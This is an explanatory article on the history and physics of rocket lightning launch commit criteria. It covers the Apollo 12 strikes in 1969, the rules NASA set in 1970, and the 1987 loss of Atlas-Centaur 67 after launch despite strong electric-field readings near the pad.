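# Lightning launch commit criteria from Apollo 12 to the current United States weather rules

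## How a rocket triggers lightning and what a launch commit criterion does

Lightning launch commit criteria are weather rules that forbid a rocket launch when lightning might strike the vehicle in flight or the vehicle might trigger lightning. NASA and the United States Air Force developed them for government launches, and the federal ranges, from Cape Canaveral in Florida to Vandenberg in California and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, share one set. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, has a closely related set called the Lightning Flight Commit Criteria. Lightning struck Apollo 12 twice during its ascent in 1969, and the first version that resembled the modern rules followed that flight.

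Most of the rules guard against triggered lightning, which a rocket or aircraft sets off by entering a strong electric field, often in a cloud that was producing no natural lightning. Roeder and McNamara, in *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, assigned eleven of the twelve rules then in force to this hazard. They thought the twelfth, on natural lightning, mattered mainly because a natural flash leaves behind charge that a rocket can then discharge.

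Engineers can build a vehicle that survives lightning in flight. In the early 1980s NASA deliberately flew an instrumented F-106B jet into thunderstorms, where lightning struck it repeatedly. For most spacecraft, however, such protection would add too much weight and cost, according to *Rationales for the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* (Willett, Merceret and colleagues, 2016), which NASA published to explain the science behind the rules. Launch teams must therefore avoid lightning, which requires knowing before the engines light whether the air along the route is dangerous.

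### A rule fixed before the countdown

A launch commit criterion is a condition, set before the countdown, that must be met for a launch to go ahead. One of the lightning rules, for example, requires waiting 30 minutes after any lightning within 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) of the flight path, with a narrow exception. The "flight path" is the whole volume the rocket could fly through, allowing for ordinary errors in guidance and performance.

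Trained weather personnel check whether the weather meets the rules. At Cape Canaveral, they come from the military's 45th Weather Squadron. If the weather breaks a rule during the launch window, the launch team holds the countdown. If the window closes before the weather meets the rules again, the team scrubs the attempt, or calls it off for the day.

Because the limits already exist, the people on duty check whether a cloud falls under a rule and whether the launch operator has "clear and convincing evidence" that the weather breaks none of the rules, rather than judging whether the cloud looks worth the risk. Missing data therefore count against the launch. Willett and colleagues call this approach "Prove It's Safe", in contrast to "Prove It's Dangerous", under which a team may launch unless somebody can show that a rule is broken.

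Applying the rules still takes judgement, because someone has to tell one kind of cloud from another and the boundaries between them are not sharp. Where several rules might apply, the operator has to satisfy all of them. But officials can use their discretion mostly to prevent a launch rather than to allow one. The "Good Sense Rule" requires the weather team to report any hazard that the written rules fail to cover, and the official with final authority must not launch into it. No clause lets that official waive a limit because the sky looks harmless, and an operator may not switch off an instrument to avoid an inconvenient reading. An operator who considers a limit too strict can propose a different one, but must show that it gives an equivalent level of safety.

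The rules also depend on one another, and a launch that satisfied only the rule for anvil clouds could still be dangerous. These layers of cloud spread out from the top of a thunderstorm, and the rule allows some flights close to them only because a separate rule keeps the rocket away from the storm that produced them.

### How a cloud becomes charged

A cloud can build up an electric field over several kilometres only if one process charges individual particles and another separates the positive particles from the negative ones.

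Most specialists attribute the first to collisions between ice crystals and graupel, or soft hail. Graupel grows when supercooled droplets, still liquid below 0 °C, freeze onto an ice particle. When a crystal strikes a graupel pellet and bounces off, charge passes between them. In laboratory experiments, the pellet becomes negatively charged if it is colder than a "reversal temperature", typically around −10 °C, and positively charged if it is warmer. The exact temperature depends on how much liquid water the cloud holds. The surface growing faster on contact tends to end up positive. Physicists have offered several explanations for this, but why the charge moves remains unsettled.

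The heavy pellets fall relative to the light crystals, so negative charge gathers in the middle of the storm and positive charge above it. Electric field sensors carried through thunderstorms on balloons detect this arrangement, usually with a smaller pocket of positive charge lower down.

A cloud can hold ice crystals, graupel and supercooled water together only in a limited band of temperature above the freezing level, so the rules pay close attention to the region between 0 °C and −20 °C. Aircraft measurements near Kennedy Space Center in the early 1990s support this choice. In a sample of 87 cumulus clouds, those whose radar echoes stayed below the 0 °C level never held electric fields above 3 kilovolts per metre (kV/m). Stronger fields appeared only after the echoes had grown above about the −10 °C level, and lightning only after they had passed about −20 °C. Strong fields also occur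 at the warm end of the band, where falling ice begins to melt, though researchers still dispute the mechanism.

Once a cloud reaches the cold part of the band, its electric field can strengthen quickly. In one growing Florida cumulus, an aircraft recorded a rise from about 3 kV/m to more than 15 kV/m between two passes three minutes apart. A New Mexico cloud went from its first detectable electrification to lightning in four minutes.

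Charge takes much longer to leave. Air conducts electricity through small ions, which are molecules that have gained or lost an electron. In clear air at 10 km altitude, these ions can neutralise a patch of charge with a time constant of roughly 20 seconds. Inside a cloud, the ions stick to droplets and ice, so few remain free to carry current. A strong field reduces their number further by driving them onto cloud particles faster. The current that drains the charge is proportional to the number of free ions multiplied by the field, so the loss of ions cancels the effect of the stronger field and the current stays constant. The field then drops by a fixed amount each second, rather than by a fixed fraction as in clear air, and in a dense anvil that amount can be small.

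Aircraft data broadly agreed with this model, but Willett and colleagues could not use them to confirm it. In more persuasive direct measurements, fields of 35 and 71 kV/m persisted in the remains of two storms for at least 20 minutes after the last flash, and strong fields in one New Mexico anvil lasted for more than an hour. A storm that has stopped producing lightning may therefore still hold enough charge for a rocket to trigger a flash.

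### From a strong field to a flash

An electric field pushes the free charge in a conductor towards its ends. A rocket in a vertical field therefore becomes positive at one end and negative at the other, and the field in the air just beyond each end becomes far stronger than before. The exhaust adds to this effect because hot gas, traces of sodium and potassium in the fuel, and glowing particles supply free charge, making the plume behave as an extension of the rocket. Night-time video of the Space Shuttle and the Titan showed a glowing plume about 300 m long, while the Titan itself was roughly 60 m long.

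Roeder and McNamara put the concentration of the field near a large rocket at more than a hundredfold. That figure allows a rough estimate of the danger level. Air at sea level breaks down, meaning that it begins to conduct, in a field of about 3 million volts per metre. If the rocket multiplies the surrounding field by 100, then the ambient field (the field before the rocket arrives) needs to be only

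3,000,000 V/m ÷ 100 = 30,000 V/m, or 30 kV/m.

Thinner air breaks down more easily. If the breakdown field falls in proportion to air density, as is usually assumed, it drops to about a third of its ground-level value at 10 km, or 1 million volts per metre. Dividing by the same factor of 100 gives an ambient field of 10 kV/m. By this estimate, fair weather poses no problem. The field near the ground on a clear day is at most a few hundred volts per metre, and a hundred times that is only about one per cent of the breakdown field there.

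The estimate explains why a rocket can start a flash that the cloud could not start alone, but Willett and colleagues are "profoundly skeptical" of using enhancement factors to predict one. The factor depends on the sharpness of the tip as well as the length of the conductor, and a real rocket has antennas and small flaws that are far sharper than its nose. Ice and water hitting the skin briefly create even sharper points. These impacts also charge the rocket by an amount that nobody knows in advance.

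Breakdown at the tip leads to lightning only if the discharge heats a thread of air into a leader, a hot conducting filament that can grow. The leader can keep growing only if the surrounding field is strong enough over a large enough volume. When it does, a positive leader departs from one end of the vehicle, a negative leader follows from the other a few milliseconds later, and together they develop into a discharge several kilometres long. The large currents at that stage cause the damage.

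In a 1996 experiment in Florida, Willett, Davis and Laroche separated these steps. They triggered nine flashes, each time firing a sounding rocket to measure the electric field and, seconds later, a second rocket that trailed a grounded wire. Brief discharges began at the tip of the wire when it had climbed 102 to 213 m, but they died out. A leader that survived appeared only after the wire had risen another 164 m on average. The field there was barely stronger, but the wire spanned about two and a half times the voltage. The flashes needed about 4 million volts between the ends of the wire, and the lowest value was 3.3 million.

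The Lightning Advisory Panel, the group of atmospheric-electricity scientists who recommend changes to the rules, built its own threshold on that lowest value:

1. Vehicle and plume together measure about 360 m. Because they float free of the ground, the panel counted only half that length, 180 m.
2. Dividing 3.3 million volts by 180 m gives about 18 kV/m at sea level.
3. Scaling by air density gives about 6 kV/m at 10 km.
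4. A safety factor of two brings the figure down to 3 kV/m.

At each altitude, the enhancement estimate is within a factor of two of the panel's figure without the safety factor. The agreement is partly coincidence, because the two calculations describe different stages of the process and a sharper tip would change only one of them.

The panel thought its 3 kV/m threshold might be too cautious by as much as a factor of six. The deliberate safety margin accounts for a factor of two, and a factor of up to three comes in because some theoretical work suggests that the threshold hardly falls with altitude. The panel's value could also be too high. One exhaust model, which the panel discounted, predicted a conducting plume about 1,040 m long near 10 km altitude, and the same calculation with that length gives about 2 kV/m, even without the safety factor. But a leader's channel needs a certain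 field to stay hot, whatever the length of the conductor. The panel put this minimum at about 1.8 to 3.1 kV/m at 10 km, so its threshold is already close to the lowest value that seems physically possible.

### Danger without natural lightning

For decades specialists argued over whether aircraft triggered the lightning that struck them or flew into natural flashes. Radar observations showed that the F-106B triggered its own strikes. Mazur, Fisher and Gerlach reported in 1984 that, in their 1982 data, the echo from every strike to the jet began on top of the aircraft's own echo and spread outward, and that natural flashes that began elsewhere never hit it. Willett and colleagues estimate that aircraft and spacecraft in flight trigger at least 80 to 90 per cent of the strikes to them.

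A cloud can hold a dangerous electric field for an hour and discharge only when something flies into it. The speed of the flying object helps explain this. A motionless conductor leaks charge into the air around its tips, and that charge shields the tips from the field, but a rocket moves fast enough to leave the charge behind.

So the absence of thunder is weak evidence of safety. Launch records loosely support this. Vandenberg has close to the fewest thunderstorms in the United States and Cape Canaveral close to the most, yet Roeder and McNamara cite figures showing that, before the rules changed in 1998, the lightning rules scrubbed 5.4 per cent of launches at Vandenberg and 4.7 per cent at the Cape. These rates measure how often the rules stopped a launch, not how often a rocket would have triggered lightning, but they do show that clouds which seldom produce natural lightning can stop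 launches about as often as Florida's thunderstorms do.

### Why the rules use substitutes

The relevant quantity is the electric field along the flight path at the moment of launch, which nobody can routinely measure. The rules of the mid-2000s included one on electric fields aloft, but launch teams did not use it because they had no field profiles.

Kennedy Space Center has a network of field mills on the ground, which measure the electric field. In each mill, a moving, grounded conductor alternately covers and exposes a sensing plate. The field induces a charge on the plate each time it is exposed, and the size of the resulting signal gives the field's strength. Willett and colleagues regard such a network as extremely important to flight safety because it alone responds to the hazard itself.

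A low reading on the ground can nevertheless accompany a dangerous field above:

- When the field at the surface passes about 1 to 3 kV/m, grass, trees and buildings start to leak charge into the air. That layer of charge shields the instrument, and readings level off. Under one New Mexico storm they stayed below 10 kV/m, while fields inside anvils often exceed 50 kV/m.
- Ions from the clear air collect on the surface of a layer cloud and form a "screening layer" of opposite charge. From outside, the cloud can then appear almost neutral.
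- A mill responds to the sum of all the charge overhead, so positive and negative regions can offset each other. As a storm decays, the reading may pass through zero on its way from one strong value to the opposite one.

Ground fog, power lines and a shallow disturbance just after sunrise can also cause false alarms by raising the reading in otherwise fair weather.

The rules therefore rely on conditions that a weather team can observe and that tend to accompany a strong field. *Natural and triggered lightning launch commit criteria* (Krider, Christian and colleagues, 2006) lists nine hazards that hold a launch, only one of which is a field reading, taken at the surface. The others include nearby lightning, anvil clouds, debris clouds from old thunderstorms, and thick layer clouds that span the levels from 0 °C to −20 °C.

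Each substitute has a physical link to the electric field. The type of cloud indicates whether it is likely to be generating charge or only storing it. The temperature at its top shows whether it has reached the layer where ice and graupel collide. Distance matters because the field around a compact charge falls with the square of the distance, and elapsed time matters because charge eventually drains away. The link can be looser than a rule's precision suggests. For example, the 30-minute wait after lightning comes from an older version of the rules, and Willett and colleagues acknowledge that its statistical support is incomplete.

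Radar reflectivity is the most quantitative of the substitutes. A weather radar sends out pulses and records how strongly water and ice return them. Reflectivity is measured in dBZ, a logarithmic scale on which a rise of 10 dBZ means a tenfold stronger return. Large particles dominate the signal. Around Kennedy Space Center, 0 dBZ corresponds well to the visible edge of an anvil, and the rules count anything above 18 dBZ as precipitation and 30 dBZ as moderate precipitation. Reflectivity is related to the electric field because the large ice particles that return a strong echo also take part in charging. In a study of 23 growing clouds in New Mexico, the electric field inside the clouds stayed below 1 kV/m until the reflectivity at 6 km had passed 40 dBZ. Later versions of the rules use more elaborate radar measures, abbreviated VAHIRR and MRR.

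A substitute for measuring the electric field is reliable only to the extent that it correlates with the field, and that correlation can vary by location. Most of the statistics behind the radar limits come from clouds over Cape Canaveral. In New Mexico, researchers have seen screening layers interact with the charge inside an anvil and strengthen the field there, an effect never observed on the Florida flights. Willett and colleagues therefore claim less statistical confidence for the rules at other launch sites, even though the same limits apply there.

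## Apollo 12, 1969: two strikes on a launch that broke no rule

On the morning of 14 November 1969, NASA had one weather rule to keep a rocket in flight away from lightning. Mission rule 1-404 forbade a launch if the flight path would carry the vehicle "through a cumulonimbus (thunderstorm) cloud formation". Newman's *Weather and the U.S. Manned Spaceflight Program* explains that the rule existed because engineers had not designed the Saturn V, the 110 m rocket that took Apollo crews to the Moon, for thunderstorm conditions. Apollo 12 flew into a cloud that held charge but was not a thunderstorm, which the rule did not cover.

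### Why the launch went ahead

A cold front was moving south across Florida. Thunderstorms near the pad had ended early the evening before, and by the planned launch time of 11:22 a.m. the front had reached Kennedy Space Center with a belt of rain about 30 km wide. According to *Analysis of Apollo 12 Lightning Incident* (Godfrey, Mathews and McDivitt, 1970), the joint report of three NASA centres, the clouds overhead extended from about 300 m to more than 6 km. The freezing level was at about 3.8 km, so ice was forming in the upper part. The tallest clouds in the area were cumulus congestus, heaped clouds that can grow into thunderstorms, though these had not yet done so.

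Walter Kapryan, the launch operations director, had to decide whether to launch. According to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, he considered a hold because he was worried about lightning. But the cloud base was 240 m, above the 150 m minimum, the ground winds were within limits, and the Apollo design permitted launch in rain. An Air Force crew reported only mild turbulence and no indication of lightning within 32 km of the pad. President Nixon's aircraft had flown through the front without turbulence, and the astronauts Slayton and Stafford told Kapryan that the weather was satisfactory.

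Kapryan also thought he had to launch then or scrub, because a pump that replenished the rocket's liquid oxygen had failed 82 minutes before the planned launch, leaving the team dependent on a backup. Some newspapers later suggested that Nixon's presence had influenced him, which he denied.

The reports that reassured Kapryan concerned turbulence and natural lightning. Only instruments on the ground were responding to the charge in the clouds, and no launch rule referred to their readings. Eight stations around the launch complex each used a radioactive source to ionise the air beside a conductor, and engineers calculated the electric field from the resulting current. In the last 22 minutes before lift-off, the field reversed direction at three of the eight stations, and at one of these it reached three times its strength at lift-off. Three stations read zero at lift-off. Nobody had corrected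 the readings for wind or for the position of the instruments, so their exact size is doubtful, but Godfrey and colleagues took the changes in the field as a sign that charge in the clouds was arranged in a complicated way.

Newman writes that Mission Control waived rule 1-404 to avoid a delay, and then that NASA could say the launch had not violated the rule. The claim of a waiver is hard to accept. Kapryan told reporters that conditions had been within the minimums and that his team would not launch into a thundercloud. Godfrey and colleagues also concluded that the rocket had not entered an active thunderstorm, so the launch did not need a waiver.

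### The first strike, at 36.5 seconds

Lightning first struck when the rocket was at about 1,950 m and hidden in cloud. Four film cameras and a television camera around the pad recorded two bright channels reaching the ground, one about 30 m from the launch tower and the other about 460 m away. The second appeared roughly 60 milliseconds after the first.

The commander, Charles Conrad, noticed a white light and heard the master alarm. All three fuel cells, which generated the spacecraft's electricity, had disconnected from its power lines. The disconnection circuit protected against sustained excess current, and even at 300 amperes it would have needed one to three seconds to act. The fuel cells could not have supplied enough energy to trip the circuit in milliseconds.

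Godfrey and colleagues traced the fault to silicon controlled rectifiers, which are electronic switches in the circuit. A signal normally turns these switches on, but they can also turn on without one if the voltage across them rises at 500 volts per microsecond, a rate consistent with lightning. A voltage above 200 volts would also have turned them on, but it would probably have damaged them, and they worked normally when the crew reconnected the fuel cells. The rapid rise is therefore the better explanation, although nobody measured it directly.

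Two batteries intended for the return to Earth took over the whole 75-ampere load. The voltage fell to about 18 or 19 volts, then recovered to 23 or 24 within milliseconds. The drop set off more warning lights and probably caused the spacecraft's computer to restart five times. It also shut down for about a minute the signal conditioning equipment, which prepares sensor readings for transmission to the ground.

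The voltage stayed high enough for the timers in the automatic abort system. That system relied on relays that stayed energised during a normal ascent, and it had a 30-millisecond delay so that a momentary disturbance would not trigger an abort.

### The second strike, at 52 seconds

The rocket had climbed to about 4,400 m, some 600 m above the freezing level, when lightning struck again. Godfrey and colleagues classed this discharge as lightning within the cloud. No camera recorded it, but it saturated a radio receiver on the ground. The second strike disabled the spacecraft's attitude reference, a platform that gyroscopes hold steady while the vehicle turns around it. The platform sits in pivoting frames called gimbals, and the computer uses their angles to determine which way the spacecraft is pointing.

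Stray voltages most likely corrupted the unit that converts those angles into numbers. One angle appeared to exceed 85 degrees, close to the position in which two gimbals line up and the platform can no longer turn freely. The computer then switched to a mode for roughly realigning the platform. Because it was still reading the measured gimbal angles during launch, each correction changed the angle it was trying to reach. The gimbals never settled, and when data returned they were turning at about 35 degrees per second. Engineers later reproduced the fault in a bench test.

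"We had everything in the world drop out," Conrad told Mission Control. To restore the missing data, flight controller John Aaron suggested switching the signal conditioning equipment to its auxiliary setting, which Live Science quotes as "try SCE to AUX". The crew reconnected the fuel cells by hand, and the cells worked properly for the rest of the mission.

The crew and controllers checked the spacecraft's systems with special care before leaving Earth orbit, according to NASA's *Apollo 12 Mission Report* (1970). The only permanent damage was to nine sensors. Four on the outer skin of the service module would have helped determine the angle of the Sun, one measured temperature on a particle detector, and four measured the propellant for the small control thrusters. The crew could get the Sun angle and propellant quantities in other ways, and none of the losses affected the mission. The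 lunar module was off during launch, so any brief disturbance there went unrecorded, but it worked properly when checked later.

### Why the Saturn V stayed on course

The Saturn V steered with its own platform and computer, separate from those in the spacecraft. Both strikes disturbed the rocket's data, and the first affected 109 of its 1,477 measurements, but no instrument failed.

The computer could also reject false readings. Just after the first strike, the measured pitch angle jumped by 2.8 degrees in 40 milliseconds. The program accepted a change of no more than 0.4 degrees in that time, so it discarded the new value and used the previous one. Less than half a second later, the readings from two counters on the same accelerometer differed by 0.45 metres per second. Both values were plausible, and the program chose the one closer to the acceleration expected at that point.

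The rocket's construction also helped. Engineers had joined the metal stages so that the outer skin formed a continuous path for current, and they had fitted covers over the sockets where launch tower cables had been attached. Two such sockets on the spacecraft had no covers. The spacecraft's designers had followed good general practice against electrical discharges but had not planned in every area for flight through a strong electric field.

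The loss of the spacecraft's platform nonetheless removed a safeguard. The crew could normally steer the Saturn's upper stage themselves, but not while the spacecraft's computer was in its realignment mode. If the rocket's guidance had also failed, they would have had to correct the fault before taking over.

### How NASA established the cause

About an hour after lift-off, reporters asked Kapryan and Stafford about spectators' sightings of lightning. Stafford dismissed them as speculation, according to *Moonport*. Kapryan said, "I think we're pretty certain that it was not lightning." He expected a strike to cause severe damage, but the spacecraft had suffered only a brief interruption. Both men added that NASA had many people watching the ascent and none had reported a flash. Data from the vehicle and film from the centre's cameras later proved the spectators right.

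A second explanation was that the rocket had charged itself by friction and then discharged to the ground. Godfrey and colleagues ruled this out by comparing energies. The channels on film were as bright as natural lightning, which implied at least 100 million joules. To estimate what the rocket could store, they treated it and its exhaust as one conductor with a capacitance of about 10⁻⁸ farads. Leakage into the air limited its charge to about 0.01 coulombs. The stored energy was therefore about

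½ × (0.01 C)² ÷ 10⁻⁸ F = 5,000 joules,

or some 20,000 times too little. The energy had to come from the clouds.

That left open whether the rocket had triggered the flashes or been hit by natural ones. In December 1969 specialists met in San Francisco to discuss the case and generally agreed that the rocket had triggered them. Their best evidence was that observers and instruments had detected no other lightning near the launch site for six hours beforehand or about six hours afterwards. The flashes came while the rocket, a 110 m conductor, was climbing through the cloud.

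In an appendix to the NASA analysis, Brook, Holmes and Moore of the New Mexico Institute of Mining and Technology reported that the channel to the ground stayed bright on film for at least seven television frames, or about 0.12 seconds. They inferred that a continuous current had carried about 20 coulombs through the vehicle. A natural stroke usually drains a small, dense region of charge within a fraction of a millisecond, so a longer and weaker flow suggested a larger region whose charge was too thinly spread to start a flash on its own. They had only one other filmed case for comparison, a flash set off by the plume of water from a Navy depth charge in Chesapeake Bay, and warned against generalising from two events.

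They also estimated how strong a field the rocket needed. They treated the rocket and its glowing exhaust as a conducting ellipsoid 600 m long and 10 m wide. For such a thin shape, with half-length c and half-width b, the field at the tip exceeds the surrounding field by a factor of roughly

K = (c/b)² ÷ [ln(2c/b) − 1] = 60² ÷ (ln 120 − 1) ≈ 950.

Air at the height of the first strike breaks down at about 2.4 million V/m, so the surrounding field needed to be only

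2,400,000 V/m ÷ 950 ≈ 2,500 V/m, or 2.5 kV/m.

A shorter conductor, with a half-length of 100 m and a sharper nose, gave 7.5 kV/m. Both values are far below the fields of up to 70 kV/m that small research rockets had recently measured in electrified clouds.

The lower estimate is close to the Lightning Advisory Panel's later threshold, but it applies only to the first breakdown of air at the tip, not the growth of a leader. Brook, Holmes and Moore recognised the difference and wrote that a discharge would die out unless the cloud could keep feeding charge into it, but they had no measurements to quantify that condition. They also did not know the charge on the rocket, which would have lowered the threshold.

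According to Godfrey and colleagues, nobody had considered that an Apollo vehicle might trigger lightning. NASA had planned for strikes to the rocket on the pad and had treated lightning in flight as a concern only when natural lightning was already near the launch complex. The effect was known, but NASA had not applied the existing research to a rocket the size of the Saturn V. Researchers had published the Chesapeake Bay case in 1961, and others had triggered lightning from a ship off Florida by firing small rockets that trailed grounded wires into thunderclouds. Aviation researchers had also studied how aircraft behave electrically in storms.

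### The rules of 1970

NASA could respond by strengthening the spacecraft or by keeping it away from charged clouds. Brook, Holmes and Moore thought it "mandatory" to make guidance electronics immune to lightning. The NASA investigators decided against changing the spacecraft's hardware and saw no practical way to protect its solid-state components further. They planned a software change for Apollo 13 to stop the computer from entering its realignment mode during launch, and otherwise relied on avoiding charged clouds.

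Before accepting that risk, they checked whether lightning could fire the spacecraft's explosive devices. They assumed a current that rose to 10,000 amperes in a microsecond. After allowing for shielding, twisted wires and the spread of current around the skin, they calculated that the most exposed firing circuit would receive a pulse of about 25 watts for 10 microseconds. The devices had withstood 1,225 watts for that long without firing.

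The investigators called their assumptions very conservative, but they assumed the current would rise at the rate that Brook, Holmes and Moore expected from ordinary strokes to ground. The power in the circuit increases with the square of that rate, so the 49-fold margin in power would cover a current that rose at most seven times as fast. That margin is still comfortable for a typical stroke, though less so for an exceptional one.

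The new rules forbade a launch if the flight path would take the vehicle:

- through a thunderstorm cloud, within 5 miles (8 km) of one, or within 3 miles (5 km) of its anvil;
- through cold-front or squall-line clouds extending above 10,000 ft (3 km);
- through middle-level cloud layers at least 6,000 ft (1.8 km) deep that contained the freezing level;
- through cumulus clouds with tops at 10,000 ft or higher.

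Apollo 12 would have broken at least the rule on frontal clouds. The last three rules covered passing fronts, deep cloud layers around large low-pressure systems, and showers drifting in from the sea, all of which can produce strong electric fields over Cape Canaveral without natural lightning. The limits in these rules were informed guesses. Brook, Holmes and Moore wrote that they could not yet give a minimum thickness for dangerous clouds, but "might guess" that clouds less than 6,000 to 8,000 ft thick posed little hazard. NASA's limit for layer clouds was 6,000 ft, the cautious end of that range.

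They had also recommended sending aircraft or small rockets into thicker clouds before a launch whenever possible, and checking for strong fields at the surface. The 1970 rules required neither. NASA began reviewing its lightning warning system, but planned no new instruments to detect a dangerous field along the flight path. It did approve new displays in the control centre for the launch tower, mainly to report when lightning struck the tower. The rules for flight still depended on identifying types of cloud.

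The new restrictions raised the chance of a delay on a February afternoon from 10 to 18 per cent and the chance of a summer scrub from 3 to 18 per cent, according to *Moonport*. Godfrey and colleagues expected a three-hour launch window to halve the probability of a delay, because the weather often improved while the team waited. Half of 18 per cent is 9 per cent, which agrees with *Moonport*'s statement that the odds of acceptable weather remained better than nine in ten for most three-hour windows. Newman and the National Weather Service both report that weather delayed only one Apollo launch, Apollo 14, and scrubbed none.

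### Apollo-Soyuz and the years to 1986

Missions with short launch windows gave NASA a stronger reason to measure electric fields directly. It sought help from Heinz Kasemir, a lightning researcher who had advised on the Apollo 12 investigation. Scientific American's *The Man Who Understood Lightning* reports that he made many research flights through thunderstorms in the 1970s and supervised the installation of electric-field sensors at Cape Canaveral. Between 1973 and 1975, NASA used special instruments, including field mills on aircraft and an additional weather radar, to help launch Skylab, the Viking missions to Mars and the joint US-Soviet Apollo-Soyuz flight. Roeder and McNamara report that some of these instruments later entered routine use, but the airborne field mills did not.

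Apollo-Soyuz was due to launch in July 1975, the worst month for thunderstorms at the Cape. At a review in June, the centre's meteorologist, Jesse Gulick, applied the mission rules to the previous year's weather. According to *The Partnership*, a history of the project, the rules would have prevented a launch on one-third of the days, sometimes several in a row but never more than four. This is almost twice the 18 per cent estimated for summer launches after Apollo 12, but one year is a small sample.

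Measuring the electric field from an aircraft offered a possible way to avoid such losses. A weak field inside a cloud could justify a launch that a rule based on cloud type would forbid. NASA managers had been discussing changes to the lightning rules since at least August 1974 and were still exchanging memos about the severe-weather rules on 20 June 1975, less than four weeks before the launch. They had also better protected the rocket on the ground by adding a 25.6 m fibreglass mast to the launch tower, with its ground wires held at least 15 m from the structure. Lightning had struck four times between 9 May and the June review without endangering the hardware.

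The next possible warning came in 1976, when a rocket that Roeder and McNamara call Atlas-38 may have triggered lightning. Its telemetry deteriorated for about 30 seconds, but the mission succeeded. Roeder and McNamara found little sign that anyone had investigated triggered lightning as the cause, and the incident led to no change in the rules. The Space Shuttle later flew under a limit on ground field-mill readings as well as cloud rules, but Roeder and McNamara describe no further major revision of the lightning criteria before 1987.

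## Atlas-Centaur 67, 1987: a rocket lost although instruments showed the danger

At 4:22 p.m. on 26 March 1987, NASA launched Atlas-Centaur 67 (AC-67) from Cape Canaveral into heavy cloud and rain. The uncrewed rocket carried a communications satellite for the US Navy. About 48 seconds later, it triggered a lightning flash that altered one value in its computer's memory. The computer then swung the engines hard to one side, and the vehicle turned across the airflow and broke up. The rocket had cost $78 million and the satellite $83 million. Field mills near the pad had recorded strong electric fields before lift-off, but the people applying the launch rules for this rocket did not use the readings.

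### Rain, cloud and distant lightning

The satellite, FLTSATCOM F-6, had waited almost a year to launch. According to *The Cape, Chapter 3, Section 6*, part of a history of launches from the site, it arrived in April 1986 and went into storage after a Delta, a different type of rocket, failed that May. Another FLTSATCOM satellite then took its place in the schedule and reached orbit in December. The countdown for F-6 began at 8:45 a.m. on 26 March 1987.

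*The Atlas/Centaur lightning strike incident* (Christian, Mazur and colleagues, 1989) describes the weather at launch as typical of a winter storm, with heavy overcast, moderate rain and occasional scattered lightning. *Meteorological Support for Space Operations* (National Research Council, 1988), a review requested by NASA, compares the conditions to those at the launch of Apollo 12. On 24 February, a month before AC-67, astronauts flying a T-38 jet had also encountered triggered lightning, in winter layer clouds near Los Alamitos, California. The council took this as a sign that the hazard was widespread.

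There seemed to be little natural lightning near the pad. Jon Busse, the NASA official who led the investigation, briefed reporters four days after the accident. He knew of a ground strike 17.8 miles (29 km) from the pad 16 minutes before launch, but of none within five miles (8 km), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Four Lightning Bolts Linked to Electrical Failure on Rocket*.

Those figures covered only lightning that reached the ground. In 1988 the National Research Council was still recommending a new system to detect lightning inside clouds, and displays in the Kennedy forecast office showing data from more of the existing detection networks. Observers in helicopters might have helped, but lightning had forced them to leave their positions, according to *Weather and launch failures*, a Space Review article written about 20 years later. The launch team therefore had reasonable evidence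 that no lightning had struck the ground nearby, but much poorer evidence about conditions inside the clouds.

### How the team reached a "go"

The article gives the fullest description of the lightning rules for this launch, though it cites no sources. As it describes them, the rules forbade a launch:

- through a thunderstorm, or within 3 miles (5 km) of one;
- within 3 miles of observed lightning;
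- through a cloud 5,000 ft (1.5 km) thick if any part of it was at freezing temperature.

Busse and a NASA spokesman both gave the lightning limit as five miles. Their figure is more reliable because they spoke within weeks of the accident. The cloud-depth rule closely resembles the 6,000 ft limit that NASA set for layer clouds after Apollo 12.

To apply these rules, the team had to know where the storms were and how deep the clouds were, but the weather made both hard to determine. The team had planned to use a reconnaissance aircraft, but conditions at its base were too bad for it to take off. Some data from passing aircraft indicated that the flight path was reasonably clear of thunderstorms, but other data indicated otherwise. According to The Space Review, launch teams at the time had a habit of gathering data until they got a favourable answer and then stopping.

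Eventually the Air Force meteorologist said, "Okay, I'm go if you are." The article argues that this reply should have stopped the countdown. The meteorologist had no vote on whether to launch. He only had to state whether the weather met the required conditions, and in the article's view his answer meant that he did not know. The news agency UPI reported in April 1987 that Air Force forecasters had told the launch director, James Womack, that conditions were acceptable. If both accounts are right, the meteorologist's conditional answer had become a clearance by the time it reached Womack.

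Such a misunderstanding was easier because people at the Cape worked in separate places. The weather experts were in the weather station, the Air Force leaders in the range control centre, and NASA's rocket and satellite staff in the blockhouse and the telemetry centre. The Space Review contrasts this with an earlier Atlas countdown at Vandenberg, where the weather officer sat in the control room with the test director. He sketched for the director how the winds aloft were about to change and persuaded him to release an extra weather balloon, over the protests of colleagues. The balloon showed that the winds exceeded the rocket's capability by 18 per cent. That case concerned wind, and one success proves little about where staff should sit, but the officer was able to explain a doubt that a simple "go" or "no go" would have hidden.

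It was also unclear who was in charge of the AC-67 launch. The Air Force had bought the satellite for the Navy, NASA had bought the rocket for the Air Force, and the manufacturer, General Dynamics, was presenting the launch as a commercial operation under its own control. The investigation board evidently saw a similar problem. *The Cape, Chapter 3, Section 6* reports that the board recommended, among other things, that NASA and its partners clarify the duties of launch team members such as weather officers and launch directors.

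### Readings at seven times the Shuttle's limit

The electric field readings at the ground were much less ambiguous than the pilots' reports. According to figures that NASA gave to UPI, a sensor near the Atlas-Centaur pad read −8,207 V/m two minutes before lift-off and −7,360 V/m at launch. In the sign convention of the current rules, a negative reading means that negative charge lies overhead. A reading of −1,000 V/m was enough to delay a Space Shuttle launch, so the field at lift-off was more than seven times the Shuttle's limit.

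A field of that strength at ground level would probably not have been enough to sustain a triggered flash by itself. The Lightning Advisory Panel's later method gives a rough comparison. AC-67 was 137 ft (42 m) long, and a 300 m plume like the Shuttle's would have made it a conductor of about 342 m. Dividing the panel's 3.3 million volts by half that length gives

3,300,000 V ÷ 171 m ≈ 19,000 V/m, or 19 kV/m at sea level.

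The stronger of the two readings was less than half this value, and the Shuttle's limit was only about a twentieth of it. Such a low limit makes sense because field readings at the ground stop rising under a highly charged cloud, so 7 or 8 kV/m there usually means a much stronger field higher up. Martin Uman, a lightning researcher at the University of Florida, told UPI that the data showed "a very highly charged cloud overhead" that could produce both natural and triggered lightning.

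NASA spokesman Hugh Harris said in the Los Angeles Times' *Rocket May Have Sustained 9 Lightning Strikes* that the readings had not stopped the launch because launch teams used them only for crewed Shuttle flights. He told UPI that the only electrical constraint for Atlas-Centaur was the ban on launching with lightning within five miles. A forecaster who accepted that description could have seen the reading of −8,207 V/m and still reported that the weather met the rules.

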